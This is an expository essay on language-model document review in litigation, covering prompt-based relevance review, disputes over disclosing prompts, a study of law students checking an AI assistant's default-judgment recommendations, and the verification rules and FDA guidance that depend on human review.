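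This is awkward for contestable design, which encourages lawyers to experiment and write down their doubts. A cautious lawyer might switch off the log, or discuss the difficult emails by telephone. She also can't easily predict who will see her records. Parker protected the city's description of its process. But eDiscovery Today's *Reliance on Self-Collection and Privilege Rejected by Court* (2023) reports that a Michigan judge in *Lyman v. Ford* rejected any argument that a search protocol is privileged. *Lyman* concerned search terms, and the same question now arises over lawyers' prompts to language models.

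A lawyer without a log has less to show a judge who asks what inquiry she made before signing. Parker trusted the city's process largely because the city could describe its training rounds and validation in detail.

The program could keep two files, based on Peck's distinction between how a lawyer marked a document and why. One would hold the marks, the final settings and the document counts, and the parties could agree to exchange it on confidential terms. The other would hold the lawyer's notes, what-if tests and abandoned cut-offs, labelled as her private preparation, and a judge could inspect it privately if a sample revealed a serious gap. Courts might not respect the division, and the engineer's lawyers would object that they most want to see the abandoned cut-offs. But a lawyer would have more reason to use the features if she knew, before the first training round, which of her actions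 the other side was likely to see.

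## Language models that review documents from written instructions

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had to infer what MSL considered relevant from how its lawyers marked documents. In a newer kind of review, the lawyer writes down what she considers relevant before the software starts, in a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary English. A large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words, then applies the prompt to each document in turn. It gives each document a label, often with a short reason and a quoted passage.

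A predictive-coding model gets its weights from the lawyer's marks, but a language model already has its weights when the lawsuit begins, and the prompt doesn't change them. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, which consists of the criteria, then the email, then a request for a label. Ahmadia and colleagues call this "zero-shot" learning because the model needs no marked examples.

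A language model helps the lawyer with the brake email because it receives the whole sentence. The earlier program deleted "our" as a stop word and counted "list" against relevance because of how she had marked emails about stock. The language model's training text also probably included many writers who used "our friend" without meaning it, but the model couldn't learn from that text who this friend is. Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron make a similar point in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024). Whether a document answers a request depends on names, dates and filings from the particular case, even though the question resembles the general ones these models handle well.

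### From first draft to full run

Relativity sells a tool of this kind called aiR for Review. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* summarises the company's documentation. The tool runs on OpenAI's models, hosted by Microsoft, and compares the text extracted from each document with the lawyer's criteria. It returns a recommendation, a rationale and citations to the passages that support it. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same documentation's descriptions of two further outputs. One is a score that "indicates how strongly relevant the document is". The other is the consideration, which results from telling the model "to argue against itself" by naming its assumptions and any facts that could reverse the prediction.

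Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, divide the work into three phases. First, lawyers who know the case write the criteria, try them on a small, varied sample, read the labels and rationales, and revise the wording. They then test the revised prompt on a random sample of the whole collection, typically about 1,000 documents if relevant ones are common enough. If recall and precision are acceptable, the program labels everything. The team learns that a definition works badly before paying for the full review. Ahmadia and colleagues add that whoever writes the prompt should not have marked or seen the test documents, because that person could fit the wording to them.

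Suppose the company's lawyer begins with this: "An email is relevant if it discusses the company's decision to dismiss the plaintiff." The program labels three emails in her sample as irrelevant. She adds a clause, "or how managers treated any employee who had reported a fault", and runs the sample again, with these invented results:

| Email | First draft | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Before we do the spring list, can we talk about our friend with the brakes?" | Not relevant | Relevant |
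| "I'm moving Petra to nights. That's her third report about the door latches." | Not relevant | Relevant |
| "Cake in the canteen at three for everyone who reported a fault this quarter!" | Not relevant | Relevant |

The email about Petra raises the same question as the twelve emails about other engineers. In the predictive-coding review, the lawyer answered it through ten quick marks that nobody could later read as a rule. Here she answers it in an eleven-word instruction, which a colleague who joins the team next month can find, disagree with and delete.

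The lawyer could exclude the cake email, which looks like a mistake, by writing "treated badly", but that would also exclude emails showing that the company thanked and promoted other engineers who reported faults. Those emails bear on the company's defence, so the cake email may belong in the folder too. She has to decide, and she can now do so by looking at a sentence and three examples.

For the brake email, the consideration might be that the label depends on "our friend" being an employee, and that the email would be irrelevant if he were a brake supplier. The lawyer can phone the production manager to check. If he confirms that the friend is the engineer, she can add "Managers sometimes call the plaintiff 'our friend'" to the prompt. She doesn't have to find a dozen similar emails and hope that they change the right weight in a model. Adding the line is close to what Kluttz and colleagues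 wanted when they suggested that knowledge might have to pass from the professional to the machine.

In a 2025 case study cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, Tara Emory tested the tool on several issues. The tool generally did well when an issue required a nuanced reading of the content, and less well when the rule combined several conditions or depended on a date. If the lawyer wants only emails from the engineer's last year, an ordinary date filter is probably safer than an instruction in the prompt.

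### Choices outside the prompt

The prompt makes the definition of relevance readable, but the labels also depend on several other choices, including the version of the model. If the vendor updates the model, the labels could change even though the lawyer's prompt stays the same. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a validation result applies to a specific configuration and collection, and that the team may need to test again after an update.

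The vendor may also add its own instructions to the lawyer's criteria, such as "If the document is ambiguous, mark it as relevant." That instruction works like a lower cut-off for relevance, so it involves a judgement about proportionality. Another vendor might tell the model to mark ambiguous documents as not relevant. A lawyer who can read only her own prompt would see only part of the instructions.

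A lawyer can read the description of the score, but she can't add up a few weights to see how the model reached it, as she could with logistic regression. She also needs a policy for doubtful documents. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest either sending a person every document below a set confidence level or treating "uncertain" as a separate category. Both options require someone to decide which documents count as doubtful.

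The same prompt can also produce different labels on different runs. Ahmadia and colleagues describe this variation as minor. Vendors can reduce it through "greedy decoding", in which the program always takes the model's most likely response instead of choosing among likely ones at random. The researchers report that, with this setting, the systems' labels are more consistent than those of human review teams. But if two runs gave the same label to 99% of the company's 400,000 emails, the labels would still differ on 4,000. The lawyer should therefore keep the labels from the run she relied on, because repeating it may not reproduce them exactly.

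Small changes in wording are a larger concern. Grossman, Cormack and Baron cite research in which slightly different prompt formats led to "wildly varying responses". In 2024, they knew of no study of this effect in e-discovery. If the lawyer changed "treated" to "dealt with" because it sounded better, she might relabel several hundred emails without noticing. A good tool would rerun the test sample after every edit and show her which labels had changed. This is the what-if test from Kluttz and colleagues' list, and it suits prompts especially well because the lawyer is editing a sentence she already understands.

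### How accurate the labels are

In 2024 Relativity published a study by Omrani and others in which generative AI found about 96% of the relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%. Grossman, Cormack and Baron criticized the study because the documents and requests were not public, an unusually large share of the documents was relevant, and the AI's precision was lower than the humans'. The study also didn't compare the AI with an established TAR method, the comparison that matters to a firm already using one.

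A later case study for the law firm Redgrave did make that comparison. Keeling and others reported that aiR achieved 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while an established process combining Relativity's older machine-learning tool with human reviewers achieved 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. In a collection with 1,000 relevant documents, aiR would have selected about 3,070 documents to find 877 of them, and the older process about 1,640 to find 644. aiR would therefore have selected roughly six extra documents for each additional relevant one, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on the case.

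*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reanalyses these results and argues that they are not comparable. Human reviewers had screened the software's selection in the older process but had not screened aiR's. Screening tends to raise precision and lower recall, so it could explain much of the gap. The two processes also made different trade-offs between finding more relevant documents and selecting fewer documents overall.

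The remaining objection is that the first-level reviewers, the engineer who wrote the prompt and the expert whose marks decided the score each had a different idea of responsiveness. If the engineer read the request as the expert did, aiR would score well even if the technology were no better. The reanalysis put the systems on equal terms in two ways. It first gave the first-level reviewers the final say over both systems' selections, then counted everything each system selected, regardless of those reviewers' decisions. In both versions the difference in effectiveness "essentially vanish[ed]".

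On this evidence, a prompt did about as well as an established TAR process in one matter. That would still be useful to a lawyer who would rather write and test two pages of criteria than mark thousands of training documents, but it doesn't justify skipping the final check.

Grossman, Cormack and Baron want researchers to test a defined tool and procedure on varied requests and collections, as the TREC Legal Track did, before lawyers rely on it. They want each review to then pass a blind check like the one in *Broiler Chicken*. They also want tests on new documents, because the old benchmarks are probably in the models' training data. A model trained on the Enron emails and their published relevance marks could do well on them and badly on the engineer's case. Their complaint about missing studies dates from November 2024, and the models have improved since then, but the argument for checking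 each review doesn't depend on how good the models are.

Ahmadia and colleagues agree about that check but not about the need for general evidence. In their view, a production is defensible if the party measured its performance, whatever technology it used. A precise measurement would be enough, but an affordable sample is often too small to provide one. The lawyer therefore has to rely partly on how the method has performed elsewhere, the evidence that Grossman, Cormack and Baron found missing.

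Results on longer legal tasks are a reason to be cautious about handing a model the whole review process. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that in an October 2026 run of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that makes other legal benchmarks, but the testing firm Vals AI conducted this run. Each task has many steps, and a model can fail the whole task through a single error, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model labels one email. Zhang and colleagues also note that models have become much better at legal reasoning and research. A lawyer could reasonably let a model apply her criteria and still be reluctant to let it choose the custodians, write the criteria and decide when the search is finished.

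### What a generated reason explains

When the program labels Petra's email as relevant, it might add, "The email describes a manager moving an employee to night shifts after she reported faults," and then quote the sentence about the door latches. Many lawyers would accept this as a reason because it connects a fact to a rule, whereas LIME could produce only a list of words with numbers beside them.

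The program or the lawyer can easily verify the quotation by searching for it in the email, and the lawyer can judge whether it supports the label. But she can't tell from reading it whether the quoted sentence caused the label. The model produces the rationale as it does any other text, by predicting a plausible continuation, and a sensible justification for "relevant" is plausible whatever led to the label. The model might have labelled the email as relevant largely because a manager sent it to the head of personnel, and the rationale might not mention this.

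Ahmadia and colleagues acknowledge that explanations "may be unfaithful and may increase reviewer overreliance", but give no figures for how often this happens in document review. They still recommend reading a sample of the rationales, because a wrong fact or bad inference in a rationale is a warning sign even when the label is correct. They also describe rationales as extra insight into the model's internal behaviour, which is too strong given their own caution that explanations may be unfaithful.

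The lawyer can test a rationale by deleting the sentence about the latches from a copy of the email and running the program on it again. If the label changes to "not relevant", the sentence probably mattered. If the label stays the same and the program produces a new reason, such as the general importance of shift patterns, she should distrust both reasons. Repeating the test on two hundred emails would give her a rough measure of how often removing the quoted passage changes the label. An unchanged label doesn't prove that the rationale was wrong, because a passage can matter without being decisive.

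An unfaithful rationale can still help a lawyer with a single document. If the rationale is that "our friend" is a supplier, and she knows he isn't, she can correct the label whether or not that mistake caused it. But generalising from the rationale is risky. She might add a line about suppliers to the prompt and assume this has corrected a hundred other labels, when the program had rejected those emails for some other reason.

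### Challenging a premise

Some researchers want programs designed so that their conclusions always follow from their stated reasons. In computational argumentation, the program stores a set of arguments and records which ones attack which. A common rule is to accept an argument if every argument that attacks it has been rejected, and to reject an argument if at least one of its attackers has been accepted.

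For the brake email, the program might start with two arguments:

- A: The email is relevant, because it discusses a list of people to dismiss.
- B: The "spring list" is a stock order, so the email is about purchasing.

B attacks A. Nothing attacks B, so the program accepts B, rejects A and labels the email as irrelevant. The lawyer then adds an argument of her own:

- C: A former manager has testified that the spring list was a list of employees.

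C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it, rejects B and accepts A, and the label changes. If B was also the reason for rejecting 240 other emails, the program can recompute those labels too. The lawyer could make the same point to a language model by adding a sentence to the prompt, but the model might leave some of the 240 labels unchanged and change unrelated ones. In the argumentation program, she can trace every change to C.

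In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) favour this approach because legal reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a conclusion holds until a better argument defeats it. They describe, for example, how to represent a precedent as three rules: one favouring the plaintiff, one favouring the defendant, and one determining which of them prevails. They also argue that the approach fits the European Union's rules on explaining and challenging automated decisions.

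These are good reasons to build such a program, but they aren't evidence that lawyers would review documents better with it. Prajescu and Confalonieri list "empirical validation in judicial settings" among the open challenges. Their main concern is people affected by a decision, rather than lawyers reviewing documents. They also point out that putting cases into a form from which a system can extract rules is complex.

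In document review, only a language model could extract the arguments from 400,000 emails at a reasonable cost, and it might misread some emails in the process. The company may also have two spring lists, one of people and one of tyres. The lawyer's attack on B would then bring in emails about tyres, much as changing the weight on "list" did. But she could see why they were included, and could limit C to emails from managers and the personnel department.

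### Whether the other side may see the prompt

A prompt would give the engineer's lawyers a written standard of relevance that they could dispute before the program applied it. It might also reveal some of the company lawyer's reasons, which Peck thought counsel should not have to disclose. The line about "our friend", for example, instructs the software but also contains something she has learned about the case that the engineer's lawyers may not know yet.

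The first American rulings on this kind of review leave the question open. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action, LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and used aiR to make the final decisions on responsiveness, and people checked samples from each category. According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR itself. They asked Judge Beeler to forbid the search strings, require LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and require it to disclose validation figures. She refused all three requests on June 30, 2026.

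Search strings could still exclude the brake email before the language model received it, and no prompt could recover it. Beeler reasoned that running aiR on several terabytes would be a substantial burden, and that the plaintiffs had not claimed any of the strings was too narrow.

On the validation figures, she held that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in the production. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party can measure what the review missed. According to HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI*, the plaintiffs had also asked how LinkedIn would resolve conflicts between the AI's labels and its own lawyers' marks. LinkedIn relied on the parties' existing protocol and declined to disclose more.

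A week later, another judge in the same district entered a very different protocol in *James v. Cerebras*, because the parties had agreed to it. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its terms. A party that uses AI must disclose the model's identity, version and hosting environment, any filtering done beforehand, and all "prompts, templates, instruction sets, or parameter configurations". It must also test the discarded documents and should have an elusion rate of no more than 3%, which is a lax target when relevant documents are rare.

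These terms cover most of the choices that a prompt alone would not reveal, possibly including the vendor's own instructions. Kelly Twigger (2026), who presents a podcast on e-discovery rulings, said when she read the protocol, "I thought I would never agree to any of this." eDiscovery Today was also surprised that the parties did not treat the prompts as work product. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) states the practical lesson of the two cases in its title.

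The *Cerebras* protocol might also discourage corrections. Once a party has served its review protocol, it must send the other side a marked-up copy of any change to a prompt within three business days. Suppose the company's lawyer hears the testimony about the spring list and wants to add a sentence to the prompt. The engineer's lawyers would see the old and new wording and the date. They should welcome the correction, but they might also ask what else the old wording had missed, and a lawyer who expects that question has a reason to leave a mediocre prompt alone.

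Without an agreement, she would probably claim that the prompt is work product. The best support is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024). According to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026), a California federal court held that prompts written by lawyers can be opinion work product, which has nearly absolute protection because it reveals counsel's thinking. But those lawyers were querying OpenAI's product to support a copyright claim, not deciding which documents to hand over. Berman and colleagues compare review prompts to the written guidelines that lawyers give human reviewers, which courts generally don't require lawyers to disclose. They say it remains to be seen whether courts will accept the comparison.

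The other rulings concern people who weren't acting as counsel. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan federal judge protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who represented herself. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff treated an AI platform as a third party for privilege purposes because its terms of service let it disclose users' data, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. So both who wrote the prompt and the terms of a law firm's software license could matter.

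*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* is closer to document review. An expert witness had used AI to narrow a production to the documents she would analyse, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut held that her prompts were discoverable (Arnold & Porter, *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery*, 2026). The foundation argued that she had used "search terms", not "prompts". According to the law firm Dechert, that argument failed because her research assistant had called them prompts in a sworn declaration. Twigger reports that the district judge put the order on hold on June 3 while he considered the foundation's objection.

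Even if the ruling survives, it may not extend to a lawyer's prompts, because an expert has to explain the basis of her opinion. But the reasons for wanting to see a lawyer's prompts are much the same. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) says that prompts can reveal the assumptions behind an analysis and how the expert chose her documents. The engineer's lawyers would want to know both about the company's 9,000 emails. The two sides could agree to exchange the criteria but keep private any background notes, such as the line about "our friend". They could then argue early about Petra and the cake, but the engineer's lawyers could not reproduce the labels, which also depend on the notes.

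## Whether a lawyer's review catches the tool's errors

When a language model labels an email and quotes a sentence in support, the lawyer can accept the label or overrule it. Rules on lawyers' use of AI assume that she will usually choose correctly. Researchers call accepting right output and rejecting wrong output "appropriate reliance". In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured it on a real legal task, using a tool they designed with judges and staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

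### Debt cases that nobody defends

A court gives a default judgment when the defendant hasn't responded to the lawsuit. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles, defendants respond only 6% of the time. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue the borrowers. California law lists what a debt buyer must allege and prove. Since there is usually no defendant to object, court staff have to notice anything missing. They handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements.

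Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal time limit. An inconsistency that should have reduced the amount awarded appeared in 10%, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. Of the 188 cases, 92 came from a random sample of requests. The court had granted every one, though six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

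Law students created the answer key after a lawyer trained them to apply written guidelines. Three students marked each case, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the majority view went into the key. Their agreement before the majority vote ranged from 88% to 100% depending on the requirement, so some of the "errors" in the audit may be differences of opinion.

### Quotations before conclusions

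The tool, called the Default Assistant, checks seven requirements, most of which have several parts. For example, the complaint must state the date of the last payment, sworn evidence must support that date, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. If one part fails, the requirement fails. For each part, the program works as follows:

1. It converts the case file, about 55 pages on average, into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that best match the question.
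2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs to answer the question.
3. The program looks for each of these in the original file. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the others with the exact wording from the file.
4. The model receives the surviving passages and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

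The reviewer might read that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, with the supporting sentence from page 2 of the complaint. She can open that page, see the sentence highlighted, and record her own decision. The model has to find its evidence before reaching a conclusion, and the program checks that the evidence exists. The conclusion can still be wrong, but the reviewer can check it against the quoted sentence.

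The lawyer can overrule any recommendation, but from her screen she can't change the list of requirements, the instructions to the model or the number of pages it retrieves. Suppose a bank statement on page 41 gives a different date for the last payment, but that page isn't among the ten retrieved. The assistant could quote the complaint and the declaration accurately and still wrongly recommend "Satisfied". Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval rarely failed in the cases they used to develop the tool.

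Another concern is lock-in, where software makes a court's current practice harder to change. Several of the Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements. The developers built each requirement as a separate module so that someone could edit it, but they acknowledge that changing a rule in software still takes more work and skill than changing it in a memo to staff.

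### What 66 law students caught

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Everyone received 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. Both groups had the same case files and checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but only the group with the assistant saw its recommendations and citations. The comparison covers 204 case reviews from each group.

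Students with the assistant correctly judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They also spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement, and their confidence hardly changed.

An accuracy score combines two kinds of mistake, missing a defect and rejecting a valid claim. The table lists them separately, as numbers of reviews calculated from the study's published rates. Each pair gives the number without the assistant, then with it.

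| Requirement | Defects | Defects missed | Valid claims rejected | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 | 24% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 18% |
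| Defendant's agreement to the debt | 0 | – | 10 → 4 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | 7 → 3 | 30% |
| Total | 89 | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 | |

The assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid claims, which accounts for 68 of the 76 mistakes avoided. This matters to plaintiffs and to a busy court, but a defendant whose wages are at risk needs the reviewer to find the defects. The improvement there was much smaller, from 75% of defects found without the assistant to 84% with it.

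Accuracy scores can be misleading, as the third row shows. Accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, the smallest gain in the study, but missed defects fell from seven to one, while students rejected five more valid claims. Worledge and colleagues describe the drop in missed defects as one or two cases, but their own figures show a drop of six. A court worried about debtors paying too much might find the assistant most useful on this requirement. These numbers are small, though, and the reductions in total errors were statistically significant only for the payment date, the address and the balance.

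The checklist, the training and the extra time also helped students find defects. Even without the assistant, students rejected eight of the eleven claims with the most serious kind of defect, and they rejected nine with it. The court had rejected none of the six in its random sample. Worledge and colleagues point out that the court's standard procedure doesn't include an explicit checklist like the study's, and that checklists alone can improve accuracy.

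The time saving may also shrink in a real court. At the average speeds in the study, seven requirements would take about 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Court attorneys are more experienced than the students and already spend only four minutes per case, so they might gain accuracy without saving any time.

### When the assistant was wrong

The same arithmetic gives 1,428 decisions per group, seven for each review. Students working alone were wrong on 167 of them, and students with the assistant were wrong on 91. The assistant's recommendations alone would have been wrong on about 106. Students with the assistant therefore did slightly better than the assistant alone, though Worledge and colleagues didn't find that difference statistically significant.

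They report that students caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes. If so, at most 52 of the students' own 91 mistakes came from following a wrong recommendation, and at least 39 occurred where the assistant was right. Some of these may be due to the time limit, because the study counted unanswered requirements as satisfied, but students must also have overruled correct recommendations.

We can work out when a review helps on average. Suppose a tool is right with probability $p$. The reviewer accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is

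$$pa + (1-p)c$$

which is better than the tool alone only if

$$(1-p)c > p(1-a)$$

The Default Assistant was right about 92.6% of the time, so a reviewer who corrects half its mistakes will still make the results worse if she overrules more than 4% of its correct answers. If the tool were right 99% of the time, that limit would fall to about 0.5%, because there would be fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overrule.

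The formula gives every mistake the same weight. If a reviewer stops one unlawful judgment and wrongly asks two debt buyers to clarify an address, she lowers the accuracy score but may have improved the outcome. A court that adopts such a tool should therefore measure missed defects separately from unnecessary queries, and count the serious defects on their own.

The assistant also led some students into mistakes. Among the decisions where its recommendation was wrong, Worledge and colleagues found a few on each requirement that unaided students got right and aided students got wrong. The gains from following correct recommendations outweighed these losses. But the students used the tool for one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that weeks of use could make people trust it too much or too little. They plan a year-long study at the court. The students were also in a controlled study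 whose purpose was to check cases, so they may have been more attentive than the many lawyers who show little curiosity about their software.

A person reading one case at a time would probably miss some errors, such as a tool treating defendants differently because of their names. Worledge and colleagues tested for this by giving the defendants in 155 cases different names associated with particular races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

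### Reasons to agree and evidence to check

Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier experiments had found that some explanations made people more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. They cite Bansal and others (2021), Jacobs and others (2021) and Kim and others (2025). The explanations included those that highlight the influential parts of an input, as LIME does, and those that a model writes in ordinary prose. A reader can find such an explanation convincing without being able to check it.

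Worledge and colleagues see more promise in explanations that let users verify a recommendation against relevant evidence. Citing Fok and Weld (2024) and the same study by Kim and others, they write that such explanations can reduce over-reliance and improve decisions. For the brake email, the explanation "This message alludes to the plaintiff's dismissal" gives the lawyer no evidence to check. If the tool instead linked to the manager's testimony about the spring list, the lawyer could read it and decide whether it concerned the same list.

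The Los Angeles results are consistent with this, but they don't show how much the citations contributed. The assisted group received recommendations, explanations and citations, and the comparison group received none of them. To isolate the citations' effect, researchers would need a group that saw the recommendations without the citations.

Other experiments on legal work have mostly found that AI saves time. In the research that Worledge and colleagues review, Nielsen and others (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that access to GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting, with little or no change in quality. Tan and others (2025) had four intellectual-property lawyers test a tool for checking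 dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but Tan and others didn't measure the change in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues think theirs may be the first study of a legal task to find significant and meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

They suggest that this kind of help works best where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. Savings were 30% to 34% on the requirements that made students search several pages for a fact. Savings were smaller, and not statistically significant, on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and on the agreement to the debt, where students knew where to look. In document review, a cited passage could save the lawyer a lot of time on a 60-page attachment, but would save her almost none on the brake email, which is one sentence long and doesn't identify "our friend".

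Another way to reduce over-reliance would be to have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the tool's. The Los Angeles experiment didn't test this, but its timings suggest how much time it would add. Students took about 49 seconds per requirement without the assistant and 37 seconds with it. A reviewer who had to answer every question before seeing the recommendation would need at least 49 seconds for each, so the tool would no longer save her time. If the program withheld the recommendation until she answered on only a random tenth of the questions, she would lose about 1.3 seconds per question on average, plus the time to reconsider any disagreements. Her supervisor would also learn how often her unaided answer differed from the tool's.

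### Rules that depend on careful review

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers on using generative AI. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" under the opinion, for which they can draw on other people's expertise, and they should verify its output. How much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task, and they can do less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

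New York's Part 161 took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) states as policy that courts should let lawyers and parties use AI to prepare court papers, and shouldn't make them disclose it. A model rule in its appendix requires anyone who uses AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done so, and they may face sanctions if they haven't. But each court decides whether to adopt this rule.

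Part 161 applies to briefs, affidavits and other papers that a lawyer or party prepares for a court, but not to evidence. It wouldn't normally cover a folder of 9,000 emails, for which the company's lawyer still has to make a reasonable inquiry. In both settings, the main protection against the software's mistakes is a person who reads the output and signs.

Williams, who works in the New York courts, argues that such rules substitute procedure for evidence. To rely on a tool appropriately, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to notice them. He thinks existing studies give failure rates for a few tools at particular moments but provide little evidence about how serious the failures are or how likely lawyers are to notice them. In place of that evidence, institutions use policies, training, checklists, small pilots and a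 duty to review. For example, when the New York courts approve an AI tool for their staff, the approval means that the product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task.

Williams's clearest example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi from June 2026. A law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently, but one of the firm's lawyers still filed documents with fabricated material. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI tools. Williams objects that the policy didn't say how much checking this tool and task required. That is fair, but looking up the cited cases would probably have exposed the fabricated ones. *Withers* also shows that a lawyer may ignore a good procedure, and better statistics wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

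Williams's distinction between two kinds of error is more useful. Errors of commission are in the output, such as a made-up case or a misquoted judgment, and a lawyer can check them against a source. Errors of omission are things the tool left out, such as a decision the court has to follow, and nothing in the output shows that they are missing. Williams concludes that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work, so reviewing the output can't satisfy the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

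Williams's claim goes too far, because reviewers can catch some omissions. A specialist in employment law would notice at once if a brief on dismissal left out the leading case. A checklist can also help. If it includes sworn evidence of the debtor's address and there isn't any, the reviewer can see the gap. But Williams is right about omissions that neither the reviewer nor the checklist anticipates, such as the brake email.

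Errors of commission can be hard to catch too. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who put errors into legal briefs and ran automatic citation checkers on them. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The checkers reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescriptions of real cases, which someone has to read the judgment to find.

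### Measuring what reviewers miss

Williams treats e-discovery as the exception because its omissions are measurable. The collection is finite, people can mark a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard allows some rate of error. The company's lawyer can sample the discarded emails, but a brief written by a model leaves no comparable set of discarded material to check. Williams calls the e-discovery evidence "robust", which is a little generous given how imprecise affordable samples are.

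The Los Angeles study provides some of the evidence Williams wants, because it shows how often people corrected one tool on one task. It also suggests that procedure can work, since trained students using a checklist but no AI found many serious defects. But nobody can tell which procedures work until someone tests them.

Few lawyers could run such a test themselves. A researcher needs about 96 of a tool's mistakes to estimate, within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share of them reviewers catch. If the tool is wrong 7.4% of the time, as the Default Assistant was, finding that many mistakes requires around 1,300 decisions, each with a reliable correct answer. Legal aid groups in New York are nevertheless advised to measure their own error rates. Williams argues that legal institutions and computer scientists should share this work, because otherwise it falls on the people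 least able to do it.

### A law that rewards reviewable design

The duties in New York fall on the people who use a tool, while an American law on medical software gives the software's makers a reason to design for review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that help with clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device.

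A program has to meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals from the body. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Its purpose must be to let that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

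The FDA (2026) issued its current guidance on January 29, replacing a version from January 6. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating the program's purpose and inputs, and by describing in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. The program should also show the user relevant unknowns in the individual case, including missing data. The FDA wants developers to put the most relevant information first so that doctors can find and review it.

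One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the clinical guidelines it used, shows how the patient's information matches them and indicates whether anything was missing from the record. This program can qualify for the exemption. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis can't, partly because a doctor facing an emergency probably won't have time to check the basis for it. The FDA attributes this to automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it says increases when they must act urgently.

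The FDA already excluded urgent decisions before 2026, but under a different condition. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the January revision moved this limit to the condition on independent review but did not clarify when a decision counts as time-critical. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency made such changes on January 6 without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

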